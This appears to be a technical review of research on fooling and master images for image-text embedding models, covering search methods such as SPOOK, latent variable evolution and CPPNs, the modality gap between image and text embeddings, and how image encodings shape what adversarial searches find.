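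Other versions of the models were also vulnerable. OpenCLIP with ViT-B/32, which cuts the image into larger patches, had an ASR@1 of 91.3% for ImageNet labels and 80.5% for Flickr30k captions. Its SPOOK images scored higher than those for ViT-B/16, but the target ranked first slightly less often because the ranking also depends on the scores of competing labels.

With DINOv3, the success rate (ASR@1) fell as the encoder grew, from 96.5% for the small version to 85.8% for the base and 72.5% for the large. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and all had the same budget of 50,000 queries, so the large encoder may need a longer search. The large encoder's median score was 0.689, higher than the base version's 0.637, so its lower success rate doesn't mean that high scores were generally out of reach.

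### Random dots don't work

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the dots worked only because any scattering of colour on a white page makes the encoder match the image to some arbitrary label. For each target, they made a control image with the same number of changed colour values, but with random positions and random new values.

The control images, in which dot positions and values were both randomised, performed at chance level. Their ASR@1 was 0.1% in all three settings, and the intended target ranked on average between 499th and 514th. SPOOK's success therefore depends on which changes it keeps. But because the control randomises positions and values together, it doesn't show whether a dot needs the right position, the right colour or both.

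Random dots lowered the OpenCLIP scores. On ImageNet labels, the average fell from 0.176 for the blank canvas to 0.138. A typical edit therefore lowers the score slightly, and the search has to find the exceptions. It kept fewer than 1 in 100 of its proposed edits on OpenCLIP and just under 1 in 50 on DINOv3.

That is far below the first-order estimate for gradient searches. If the changes were small enough for the estimate to hold, about half would raise the score. SPOOK's changes are large, since an edit on a white canvas lowers a value by half its full range on average. The rule also accepts only a strict rise, so an edit fails if its effect is lost to rounding.

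Each accepted edit also had only a small effect. For ImageNet labels, the edits raised the score by 0.155 in total, or about 0.00035 each. A service that rounded its scores to two decimal places would hide nearly all such gains, and the search would stall.

### White, black and noisy canvases

When Gupta and colleagues repeated the search from a black canvas and from dense random noise, changing nothing else, the starting canvas made a large difference.

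| Starting canvas | ASR@1, OpenCLIP, ImageNet | ASR@1, OpenCLIP, Flickr30k | ASR@1, DINOv3 | Score before and after (OpenCLIP, ImageNet) | Edits kept (OpenCLIP, ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% | 0.176 → 0.331 | about 437 |
| Black | 35.3% | 19.6% | 69.4% | 0.189 → 0.260 | about 166 |
| Random noise | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.156 → 0.165 | about 45 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between canvases to the ratio of signal to background. A few accepted edits can shape the whole embedding of a uniform canvas because they are nearly all of its visible content, whereas the varied background of a noisy canvas masks their effect. The starting score can't explain the difference, because the black canvas began with a higher score than the white one and finished with a lower one.

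This fits the contrast between uniform and noisy canvases, but black is as uniform as white, so something else must account for the gap between those two. That factor affects OpenCLIP much more than DINOv3. One clue is that results on the black canvas were very uneven. For ImageNet labels on OpenCLIP, the mean rank was 66.5 but the median was 6, and the median search kept only about 105 edits. Many searches apparently got stuck early while others did well.

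The edit counts also suggest that, for ImageNet labels on OpenCLIP, the search failed on noise mainly because useful edits were much harder to find. It accepted about ten times as many edits on white as on noise. The gain per accepted edit differed less, at about 0.0002 on noise, 0.00035 on white and 0.0004 on black. On DINOv3, the search accepted fewer edits on noise and also gained far less from each.

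High-scoring images probably do exist near the noisy canvas for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, since gradient ascent from random static succeeded on a ViT-L/14 model. But gradient ascent changes all the colour values at once, whereas SPOOK's budget would let it change at most a third of them even if it accepted every proposal.

Another weakness of greedy search is that it judges each edit alone. If two edits would each lower the score by 0.0001 but together would raise it by 0.0005, SPOOK rejects whichever comes first and never tries the pair. It also can't undo an early edit that turns out to block better ones. CMA-ES is less prone to this problem because each candidate changes thousands of latent numbers at once, and the next mean combines several good candidates rather than one.

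### What each search costs

SPOOK looks far cheaper than latent variable evolution until one allows for the number of labels.

| | Latent evolution, painting titles | Latent evolution, ImageNet labels | SPOOK, ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per image | 10 | 25 | 1 |
| Numbers open to change | 7,056 | 3,136 | 150,528 |
| Images scored per search | 558,000 | 1,400,000 | 50,000 |
| Images scored per label | 55,800 | 56,000 | 50,000 |
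| Typical final score | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The two methods use almost the same number of queries per label, but this is largely a coincidence, since the researchers chose the number of iterations in each case. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Freiberger and colleagues needed one image that scored well on every label at once, while SPOOK makes a separate image for each label, so covering 25 labels takes 25 images and 1.25 million queries. The models differ too, so a score of 0.33 on one is not equivalent to 0.33 on another.

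The query counts above assume that each query embeds an image and returns its scores for all the labels. If each query returns only one score, latent variable evolution needs 5.6 million queries for the ten titles and 35 million for the 25 ImageNet labels, while SPOOK still needs 50,000 per label.

SPOOK can also work with rankings alone, because the searcher only has to know which of two images ranks higher for the label to accept or reject an edit. A search engine that hides its scores might still reveal this through the order of its results. Latent variable evolution for a single label could use rankings too. But with several labels, it has to find each candidate's lowest score, which requires scores that are comparable between labels.

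A search of 50,000 queries takes little time on the searcher's own hardware. Gupta and colleagues ran searches for all 1,000 ImageNet labels on OpenCLIP in 2.36 hours, using a single NVIDIA H200, a high-end graphics processor. That is 50 million images at 0.17 milliseconds each, or about 8.5 seconds per label. The searches for Flickr30k captions took 2.29 hours, and those on DINOv3 took 3.16 hours.

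These times depend on processing many targets in parallel. Within one SPOOK search, each proposal builds on the outcome of the previous one, so the queries have to run in sequence. If a remote service took a tenth of a second to answer each query, a search for one label would take about 83 minutes. CMA-ES can submit a whole batch at once and needs the scores only before the next iteration. If the same service accepted 31 images in parallel, the CMA-ES search for the ten painting titles would take 30 minutes, even though it scores eleven times as many images as the SPOOK search.

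## One image that matches many labels, and the gap between image and text embeddings

A master image has to score well with every label on a list, so the search needs a single number that sums up how an image does on all of them. Freiberger and colleagues used the lowest score. For labels c₁ to cₙ, their searches minimise

L(x) = −minₖ s(x, cₖ)

where s(x, cₖ) is the CLIP score of image x with label number k. Lowering this loss means raising the score of whichever label currently matches worst.

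### Why the lowest score rather than the average

Maximizing the average score would let the search neglect difficult labels. An image that scores 0.60 with five painting titles and 0.10 with five others averages 0.35. An image that scores 0.34 with all ten has a slightly lower average, but it beats every painting on its own title, since no painting scored above 0.33. In a search engine, this image would come first for all ten titles, while the image with the higher average would come first for only five.

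Averaging also reduces the list to one target, the mean of the labels' unit embeddings, because an image's average cosine with the labels equals the dot product of its unit embedding with that mean. If most of the labels are similar, the mean lies closer to them than to the rest. Suppose nine labels are dog breeds with a cosine of 0.8 between any two, and the tenth is "grand piano", with a cosine of 0.3 to each breed. The direction with the highest average has a cosine of 0.90 with each breed and 0.43 with the piano. The direction with the highest minimum has a cosine of 0.77 with all ten labels.

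Maximizing the minimum score means raising whichever label scores worst. After a few gradient steps another label becomes the worst, so the search raises them in turn and their scores end up close together. However, one label that is hard to match can limit how high all the others score.

### Ten paintings and one image

Freiberger and colleagues first tried this loss on the titles and artists of ten famous artworks. The table compares the artworks with the three master images, one found by gradient search from noise, one by gradient search limited to small changes to an existing picture, and one by latent variable evolution.

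| Image | Scores with the ten titles |
|---|---|
| Artwork, its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Artwork, the other titles | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Random noise | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Master image from gradient search | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Altered picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Master image from latent variable evolution | just over 0.33 |

The three master images all match the titles better than the artworks do, but by very different margins. The image from gradient search scores about 0.21 higher than the best-matching artwork, and the altered picture scores at least 0.12 higher. The evolved image leads by less than 0.01, so a slightly better reproduction of one painting might beat it. The best-matching artwork is about 71 degrees from its title, while the image from gradient search is about 57 degrees from each of the ten titles.

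### ImageNet labels, targeted and untargeted

In the artwork test, each title had only one true match for a master image to outscore, whereas each ImageNet label has 50. Freiberger and colleagues picked 25 labels at random and made one master image with each method. They also scored these images on the 975 labels not used in the searches.

| Master image | POI, 25 targeted labels | POI, 975 untargeted labels |
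|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Altered picture | 99.76% | 88.63% |
| Latent variable evolution | 97.92% | 74.02% |

The image from gradient search outscored about seven in eight photographs of things it was never meant to match. The evolved image scored close to 0.30 with the targeted labels. Its scores with the untargeted labels mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.3, averaging about 0.27, and were distributed almost like those of real photographs with their own labels.

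Freiberger and colleagues suspected that this spread comes from related meanings. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in trees from general to specific, so 25 random classes will have relatives among the other 975. To test this, they listed narrower terms for the nouns "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". They altered a picture to match half the terms for a noun and then scored it on the other half. The picture scored only slightly lower on most of the untargeted terms than on the targeted ones, and just as high on some.

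This shows that a master image for some kinds of dog also works for other kinds of dog. It doesn't show that the image works because the labels are related, since the comparison was between terms for the same noun. Showing that would also require an image aimed at dogs to do clearly worse on vegetables.

Adding more target labels lowers the images' scores surprisingly little. Between 25 and 100 labels, the average score dipped at 50, rose slightly at 75 and fell slightly again at 100. Freiberger and colleagues then altered existing pictures to target up to all 1,000 ImageNet labels. They made ten images for each list length, varying the starting point and the label order. Scores fell as the lists grew, but even the images targeting 1,000 labels scored at least as high as most ImageNet photographs did with their own label.

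The effect also occurs in other kinds of model. Freiberger and colleagues altered pictures to fool three other models, using 25, 50, 75 and 100 ImageNet labels. Two were later designs, BLIP, which is also trained to write captions, and SigLIP, whose loss scores each image-text pair separately instead of relative to the other texts in the batch. On both, the altered pictures clearly outscored ImageNet photographs. The third, a CLIP model with a large ResNet in place of a vision transformer, was somewhat less vulnerable, and the altered pictures scored about as well as the photographs.

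### How one direction can suit a thousand labels

A thousand labels would be an impossible target if their embeddings pointed in unrelated directions, but they all lean the same way. Suppose that n text embeddings have length 1 and that any two of them have a cosine of r. Add them up and call the sum S. The product of S with any one label is 1 + (n − 1)r, because the label contributes 1 and each of the others contributes r. The squared length of S is n times that amount. The cosine between S and each label is therefore

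√( [1 + (n − 1)r] / n )

No other direction has a higher minimum score, because the lowest of n scores can't exceed their average, and the direction of S has the highest average.

| Number of labels | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

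With unrelated labels (r = 0), the best possible score shrinks towards zero as the list grows, but with any positive r it levels off at √r. At r = 0.5, going from 10 labels to 1,000 lowers the best possible score by only 0.03, which fits the slow decline that Freiberger and colleagues measured.

It is reasonable to assume an r of 0.5. *Mind the Gap*, by Liang and colleagues, reports an average cosine of 0.51 between pairs of 5,000 captions embedded with CLIP's text encoder, with individual pairs as low as 0.01. When the cosines vary, using their average in the formula gives an upper limit on the lowest score, which even the best direction may not reach.

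Conversely, the formula implies that if one image scores at least s with each of n labels, the average cosine between those labels must be at least (ns² − 1)/(n − 1). For the ten artworks and a score of 0.54, this minimum is 0.21, so the text embeddings of the ten titles can't all be unrelated, however different the paintings look.

The same geometry offers a simpler explanation for the spread to untargeted labels. Take the best direction for 25 labels at r = 0.5, and a further label that has the usual cosine of 0.5 with each of them. Its score is

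r √( n / [1 + (n − 1)r] )

or 0.69, against 0.72 for the targeted labels. Aiming at 25 labels is thus nearly the same as aiming at all of them, even if the new label is no closer in meaning than average. In this idealised case the untargeted label keeps 96% of the score. The evolved image kept about 90%, with 0.27 against 0.30. Related meanings may well add to the effect, but most of the spread doesn't require them.

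These figures describe directions in the embedding space, and there may be no image that the encoder maps to the best direction. The strongest master image scored 0.54 with the ten titles, well below the 0.74 that would be possible at r = 0.5. The gap could be due to the encoder, a search that stopped too early, or titles that are less alike than assumed.

### The modality-gap hypothesis

The geometry explains why a good direction exists but not why photographs are so far from it. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this distance to the modality gap between image and text embeddings. If even a well-matched photograph scores only about 0.3, another image could be much closer to the texts than any photograph is, and it would be closer to many texts at once.

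Liang and colleagues measured the gap as the distance between two centroids, one the average of all image embeddings and the other the average of all text embeddings. For 5,000 photographs and their captions, the distance was 0.82. They also found an average cosine of 0.47 between the embeddings from CLIP's vision transformer, much like the 0.51 between captions. If these figures all describe the same set of embeddings, the average cosine between a photograph and a randomly chosen caption follows from them:

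(0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) / 2 ≈ 0.15

That is within the range of scores for the artworks paired with the wrong titles. Photograph embeddings are thus fairly similar to one another, as are caption embeddings, but a typical photograph embedding is not very similar to a typical caption embedding.

We can make the hypothesis more concrete by splitting each label's embedding into a part that all labels share and a part of its own. At r = 0.5, both parts have a length of about 0.71. A photograph has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the shared direction, which adds roughly 0.15 to its score for any label. The rest of its score comes from the label's own part. An image with a cosine of 0.75 to the shared direction would score 0.53 for every label without containing anything specific to any of them. This is close to the best master image's score.

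For a master image to outscore photographs on many labels, two conditions must hold. The label embeddings must lie close together, or they would have no strong shared direction for the image to match. Photograph embeddings must also lie elsewhere, or they would match that direction too and the master image would gain no advantage from it. Only the second condition is the modality gap, and the first would still hold if the image and text regions overlapped completely.

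### Where the gap comes from

The cause of the gap determines whether better training could remove it. Liang and colleagues started from what they call the cone effect, the tendency of deep networks to give even very different inputs embeddings that point in similar directions. The effect appears before any training. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. Each random set of weights produces a cone in a different place, so the image and text embeddings of a CLIP-style model start out apart.

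Training then does not bring the image and text embeddings together. When Liang and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way, the distance between the centroids grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they rotated the text embeddings to lie almost on top of the image embeddings before training, the distance grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting point affects the size of the gap, but training can create one even when the embeddings start almost aligned.

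In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager and colleagues removed the remaining differences between the encoders. They gave two image encoders the same design and starting weights, and trained both on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches by the end of training, the centroids of the two encoders' embeddings still moved 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier identified which encoder every embedding came from. At temperatures above about 0.09, the distance was only about 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance.

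Their explanation concerns the pairs that the model can't get right. At a low temperature, a true pair that loses to a wrong one adds roughly

(highest wrong cosine − true cosine) / temperature

to the loss. If the encoders can't correct the order, they can still reduce the penalty by making all the cosines more alike. From the point of view of an image, this packs the texts into a tight bundle some distance away, which is the modality gap.

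Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, instead explain how an initial gap survives training. If images and texts begin as two tight, distant clusters, early training flattens each cluster along the line between them. Once all images share one position along that line and all texts share another, the loss's attraction and repulsion cancel in that direction, provided every item receives the same total softmax weight. Training then aligns the pairs in every other direction and leaves a constant offset along that line. The loss can still fall almost to zero, because it only requires each image to be closer to its own text than to the other texts.

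These accounts are compatible, since one describes how a gap can form and the other how it can persist, but the cause of the gap is still unsettled. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and an information bias in the training data.

### Moving the centroids together

Freiberger and colleagues tested their hypothesis by narrowing the gap in a finished model and checking whether master images still worked. Let μ_I be the centroid of the image embeddings and μ_T the centroid of the label embeddings, which they computed from ImageNet's training photographs and its labels. The gap vector Δ = μ_I − μ_T points from the texts to the images. With ĝ and f̂ for an image and a label embedding of length 1, the shifted embeddings are

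ĝ′ = ĝ − λΔ and f̂′ = f̂ + λΔ

and the new score is the cosine between them. This technique comes from *Mind the Gap*. Freiberger and colleagues set λ to 0.25 to preserve as much of the model's accuracy as possible. Each centroid then moves a quarter of the way towards the other, which halves the distance between them before the embeddings return to length 1.

They tested the existing master images on the shifted model and reran all three searches with the shift in place. All figures in the table are POI on the 25 targeted labels.

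| Search | Made on the original, tested on the original | Made on the original, tested on the shifted model | Made on the shifted model, tested on the shifted model | Made on the shifted model, tested on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% | 76.64% |
| Altered picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% | 52.88% |
| Latent variable evolution | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% | 48.56% |

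The old images failed almost completely. On the shifted model, the one from gradient search beat only 40 of the 1,250 photographs. The algebra shows how this can happen. Before rescaling, the product of the shifted embeddings is

ĝ · f̂ + λ(ĝ · Δ − f̂ · Δ) − λ²‖Δ‖²

When images compete for the same label, the only new term that differs between them is λ(ĝ · Δ). With the averages from Liang and colleagues, ĝ · Δ is about 0.47 − 0.15 = 0.32 for a typical photograph. It is zero for an image equally similar to both centroids. The shift therefore gives the photograph an advantage of about 0.08, which is more than the few hundredths by which the evolved image had led typical photographs. An image even closer to the texts has a negative ĝ · Δ and loses more.

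The hypothesis predicts the collapse of the old images, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search tunes a master image to one exact scoring rule and many changes to that rule might make the image fail. A shift of the same length in a random direction would be a useful control.

The new images are a fairer test because their searches could adapt to the shift. Their results were still between 37 and 59 percentage points lower than on the original model, which suggests that the gap makes master images easier to find. But the new images also beat between 39% and 63% of the photographs, so the searches still partly succeeded with a narrower gap. Half of the original distance remained, and the experiment can't show whether this partial success depended on that distance or had another cause.

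The last column shows that images made on the shifted model did better on the original model, which they were never tuned to, than on the shifted model, while images made on the original model were nearly useless on the shifted one. A plausible explanation is that the search can easily raise the score on the original model by moving image embeddings towards the text region. The shift partly blocks this, so the search has to find features that raise the score in other ways, and those features work on both models.

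Freiberger and colleagues consider the result strong support for a close link between the gap and master images, partly because the shift was a tool for studying the gap, not a defence against master images. The evidence supports a link for the ViT-L/14 model they tested, but one list of 25 labels and one value of λ aren't enough to establish how strong the link is in general.

### Models with a smaller gap

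A model trained to have a small gap would provide a cleaner test than shifting the embeddings after training, and Mager and colleagues produced something close to one. In ordinary training, the wrong answers for an image are all texts, and those for a text are all images, so pushing the two regions apart can lower the loss. Their modified loss mixes images and texts among the wrong answers, which removes that incentive. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 model on captioned photographs with each loss. The distance between the centroids was 0.88 with the ordinary loss and 0.12 with 1% mixing. The share of images whose correct caption ranked first was 75.8% with both, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 51.9% with the ordinary loss and 54.0% with mixing.

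Raising the temperature to 0.70 shrank the distance further, to 0.02, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 15.5%. The study was about retrieval and classification, so it doesn't show whether master images are harder to find on the model trained with the mixed loss.

Chowers and colleagues narrowed the gap in trained models by removing from the gap vector any part that lies along the differences between the items being retrieved, then shifting those items by the remainder. Accuracy stayed the same, as their theory predicts, and the models changed their answers less often when the researchers added random noise to the embeddings or stored them with fewer digits. Accuracy on rephrased texts also improved. The researchers didn't search for disturbances that exploit the models' weaknesses, so these results don't show that the models would also resist fooling images.

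It does suggest how a shift could make a fooling image less effective without hurting photographs. If all photographs have the same position along the gap, shifting them changes their distances to a text by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A master image with a different position along the gap would move up or down in that ranking.

Narrowing the gap doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues got their best accuracy on satellite photographs with a smaller gap (56.5% instead of 54.1%), but on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, a larger gap worked slightly better (90.8% instead of 90.1%). *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single effect or remedy across tasks.

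### What single-label images say about the gap

Gupta and colleagues tested the hypothesis differently with SPOOK, which aims each image at one target. They ran the search on OpenCLIP with text targets, image targets and an equal mixture of the two. For an image target, the score is the cosine similarity between the candidate image's embedding and either the embedding of a photograph or the average embedding of several photographs.

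| Target | Score before and after (ImageNet) | ASR@1, ImageNet | Median rank, ImageNet | ASR@1, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.176 → 0.331 | 94.1% | 1 | 87.6% |
| Image | 0.312 → 0.623 | 27.8% | 18 | 41.2% |
| Both | 0.244 → 0.507 | 74.0% | 1 | 86.2% |

If the gap between image and text embeddings makes fooling easier, a fooling image should match a target text more easily than a target image. The success rates fit this prediction. Gupta and colleagues suggest that texts define broader or more accessible target regions than individual images do.

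The scores complicate this reading, because the search raised the cosine with image targets by 0.31 on average, twice as much as with text targets. It moved readily towards an image target, but other candidates were often just as close or closer. Each text target competes with 999 other texts, and each image target with 999 other images. If the image targets resemble one another more than the texts do, it is harder to make one of them the closest match, regardless of the gap between image and text embeddings. Measuring the cosines within each set of targets would help to separate the two explanations.

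Even for text targets, the gap could explain only part of the result. If its direction is at right angles to the differences between texts, as Chowers and colleagues argue, moving an image embedding along it changes the score with every label by about the same amount. That can make the image score higher than photographs, which POI measures, but it can't make one label score higher than 999 others, which ASR@1 measures. To put the intended label first in 94.1% of cases, the coloured dots must also move the embedding towards something specific to that label.

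The gap can't be the whole cause, because SPOOK also succeeded on DINOv3, which Gupta and colleagues used without a text encoder.

Each DINOv3 image targeted a single class, however, so the gap could still matter for master images. A test could start by measuring the cosines between DINOv3's class averages. If they are near zero, no image can score above about 0.2 with 25 classes at once, far below the 0.58 that photographs average with their own class. If the averages are about as similar to one another as CLIP's captions are, some direction has a cosine of 0.72 with all 25, and a search for a master image could show whether the encoder can produce an embedding in that direction without a modality gap.

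## How the encoding of the image decides between static, patterns and abstract art

Fooling images for the same label can look like static, a few dots, a regular pattern or an abstract painting. Many very different images can get nearly the same score because an image contains far more numbers than its embedding. A CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder turns the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image into 512. The starting point of a search and its image encoding, meaning the way it represents an image, largely determine which of these images it finds.

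### How much the score leaves open

For a small change δ to an image x, the new embedding is roughly

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + Jδ

where J is a table of derivatives with 512 rows, one for each number in the embedding, and 150,528 columns, one for each colour value. A change leaves the embedding where it was if Jδ = 0. That gives 512 equations with 150,528 unknowns, so at least 150,016 independent directions of change have no effect on the embedding, to a first approximation. A search for a high score has even more freedom, because only one number has to rise, the cosine with the label.

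This helps explain why the starting point often stays visible in the result. Random static spreads evenly over all directions, so about 99.7% of it (measured by squared deviation from plain grey) lies in directions that barely affect the embedding. A search can reach a high score without changing that part, and if it starts from a painting, it can leave most of the painting unchanged too.

The count doesn't explain why people see nothing of the label in the result. A perfect encoder with 512 outputs would leave just as many directions free, but they would correspond to harmless differences between photographs of spaniels, such as pose, lighting and background. The count also covers only small changes around one image. Researchers had to run searches to learn that static can outscore a photograph, because counting dimensions could not have shown it.

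The encoding determines which images a search can reach easily. A search that adjusts each pixel separately can reach any image, but nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static. If the search instead adjusts the corners and colours of 50 transparent triangles, it can only produce pictures made of those triangles. Each triangle takes ten numbers, so the search has 500 to adjust. That is too few to produce every possible embedding of 512 numbers, but it leaves plenty of ways to raise a single score, which doesn't require a particular embedding.

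### Separate pixels and formulas

Nguyen and colleagues were the first to compare encodings, years before CLIP. They evolved images to fool AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They scored each image by AlexNet's softmax probability for a class, averaged over ten crops and mirror images.

Their evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks an image from the archive at random, mutates it and has the network score the result on all 1,000 classes. The new image replaces the stored image for every class on which it scores higher, so a mutated lizard image may become the best one for a different lizard or for an unrelated class. Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for one class at a time gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm probably didn't decide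 how the images looked.

They tried two encodings. In the direct encoding, an image is a list of 196,608 integers that give the hue, saturation and brightness of each pixel in a 256 by 256 grid. Each integer starts at a random value and mutates independently of its neighbours. At first a mutation changes about 10% of the integers, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations.

The indirect encoding is a CPPN, or compositional pattern-producing network. This is a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it once for every pixel draws the whole image. Its nodes apply simple functions such as a sine or a Gaussian (a bell curve), and these functions produce regular patterns. Take this formula for brightness, with x and y running from −1 to 1:

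brightness(x, y) = σ( exp(−4x²) + sin(10y) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The bell curve gives the same value at x and −x, so the left half of the image mirrors the right. The sine produces about three horizontal bands. Changing the 10 to 20 produces about six, and this one mutation alters nearly every pixel in a coordinated way. Under the direct encoding, tens of thousands of numbers would have to mutate together to make the same change.

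CPPNs usually evolve through NEAT, an algorithm that mutates both connection strengths and network structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes how this preserves regularities. If one node produces a symmetric pattern, a node that evolution adds after it can inherit the symmetry. In the experiments on AlexNet, the CPPNs began without intermediate nodes and gained them over time, so evolution tried simple patterns before complicated ones.

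### What evolution found on AlexNet

After 20,000 generations, the static reached a median probability of only 21.59% over all classes, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. The CPPN patterns reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. For comparison, AlexNet gave real photographs a median probability of 60.3%, or 86.7% for those it classified correctly.

Many patterns contained features of their class. The baseball image had red stitching on white, and a starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only had to produce features that distinguished one class from the others, and could leave out the rest of the object. Separate runs found different features for the same class, so chance still had a large effect on which image appeared, even though the encoding narrowed the range of likely images.

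The patterns were least successful at fooling AlexNet on dogs and cats, which account for many of the ImageNet classes. "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" offers two possible explanations. AlexNet had seen more dogs and cats in training and may have learned them better. Also, an image can't get a high softmax probability for one breed of spaniel if it suits another equally well. A search on a raw CLIP score doesn't face this second obstacle, because an image's cosine with one label can rise regardless of its cosines with others. Such a search may also be under less pressure to find features that distinguish a class from similar ones.

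The static probably scored poorly partly because of the search. After generation 15,000, mutations change fewer than one of the 196,608 numbers on average under the schedule above, so the last quarter of the run could hardly improve the images. Averaging over shifted and mirrored crops may also have favoured patterns, since mirroring changes static but not a symmetric pattern. On LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations.

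### CPPNs can draw recognisable things

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. This was reasonable, because people had already bred some from CPPNs on a website called Picbreeder. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) compares the process to breeding livestock. Visitors chose the images they liked best from a small population, the site mated and mutated them, and they chose again. Visitors published over 10,000 images this way, some clearly recognisable as objects or animals.

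Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on a selection of Picbreeder images, and its top label often matched or resembled the name the human breeder had chosen. A CPPN can therefore draw things that both people and the network recognise, so the encoding alone can't explain the unrecognisable patterns.

Evolution may never have reached any recognisable pictures, so its results don't show that AlexNet scores the patterns higher than such pictures. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier work in which evolution failed to recreate Picbreeder images even when those images were the target. Picbreeder's visitors had found them without aiming for them, by following whatever looked interesting. A search guided only by the class probability may miss a good picture of a starfish because the intermediate steps towards it score badly.

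The patterns had some success as art. Nguyen and colleagues entered a selection in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. Of all submissions, the jury accepted 35.5% and gave awards to 21.3%, including theirs, which the university's art museum displayed. The jury's decision is evidence that the patterns were worth looking at, but the exhibition didn't test whether anyone could tell which class a pattern belonged to.

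### Static catches up on newer networks

*SPOOF* (Gupta et al., 2025) repeated both experiments on AlexNet and two later classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also added the dot-by-dot search that later became SPOOK, starting from a black canvas. The table gives the median probability for the target class and the average number of queries per class.

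| Classifier | Patterns, 2,000 queries | Static, 8,000 queries | Patterns, 50,000 queries | Static, 50,000 queries | Dots, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 25.89% | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 28.67% | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 95.08% | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

The columns with 2,000 and 8,000 queries follow the original settings, and the AlexNet results are close to the original ones. On ViT-B/16 the order reverses, with static at 95.08% and patterns at 79.48%. Static had the advantage of four times as many queries in that comparison, but it also leads when both get 50,000.

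The larger budget removes the patterns' advantage on AlexNet as well and leaves only a small one on ResNet-50. So these convolutional networks also classify other kinds of images with high confidence, but evolution finds patterns with far fewer queries.

With 50,000 queries per class, evolving patterns for AlexNet took 73.8 hours on an NVIDIA H200, while evolving static took 1.9 hours. Static also finished sooner under the original settings, even though it used more queries.

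It isn't clear why static fools ViT-B/16 so easily. Gupta and colleagues suggest that images it classifies with high confidence are common among noise images, but this describes the result more than it explains it. The three networks compared differ in both design and training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

The images' appearance varies much less between classifiers than the probabilities do. Gupta and colleagues show examples for classes such as chain-link fence, maze and quilt. On all three classifiers, the CPPNs produce structured patterns, the direct encoding produces dense noise and the third method produces sparse dots. This is the clearest evidence that the encoding and starting canvas determine the general appearance of a fooling image, while the model affects how easily a search succeeds.

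All these networks are classifiers with a fixed list of classes. The ViT-B/16 here has the same basic design as the image encoder in some CLIP models, but it was trained to choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, not to match images with captions. Results for one kind of model may therefore not hold for the other. On the classifiers, the search with dots worked best when it started from a black canvas and was only modestly slower from a white one. Even starting from random noise led to high confidence, most easily on ViT-B/16. In a nearly identical search on OpenCLIP, Gupta and colleagues had far more success starting from white than from black, and almost none starting from noise.

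### Triangles scored by CLIP

Fooling images for CLIP-style models also vary in appearance. Gradient searches on individual pixels produce static, latent variable evolution produces grainy patterns, and SPOOK produces dots on a white background. These results come from separate studies that also differ in model and search method, so they don't isolate the effect of the encoding as the SPOOF comparison does.

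*Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity* (Tian and Ha, 2021) used another encoding, which builds images from transparent triangles and produces pictures that look deliberately composed. Each triangle has ten numbers, six for the positions of its corners, three for its colour and one for its opacity. The search can hide a triangle by making it fully transparent, so the number of triangles set for an image is only a maximum.

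The search used PGPE, an evolution strategy that tries random variations of all the parameters and uses their scores to estimate which direction raises the score. It needs no gradients from CLIP or from the program that draws the triangles. Its computing time per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while that of CMA-ES grows faster.

Three further choices affected the result:

- CLIP scored random crops of each picture, and the search used their average. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions would therefore gain little.
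- The triangles lay on a background of random noise, which stood for uncertainty about the parts of the canvas that they left uncovered.
- No triangle could be more than 10% opaque, so that those in front would not hide those behind.

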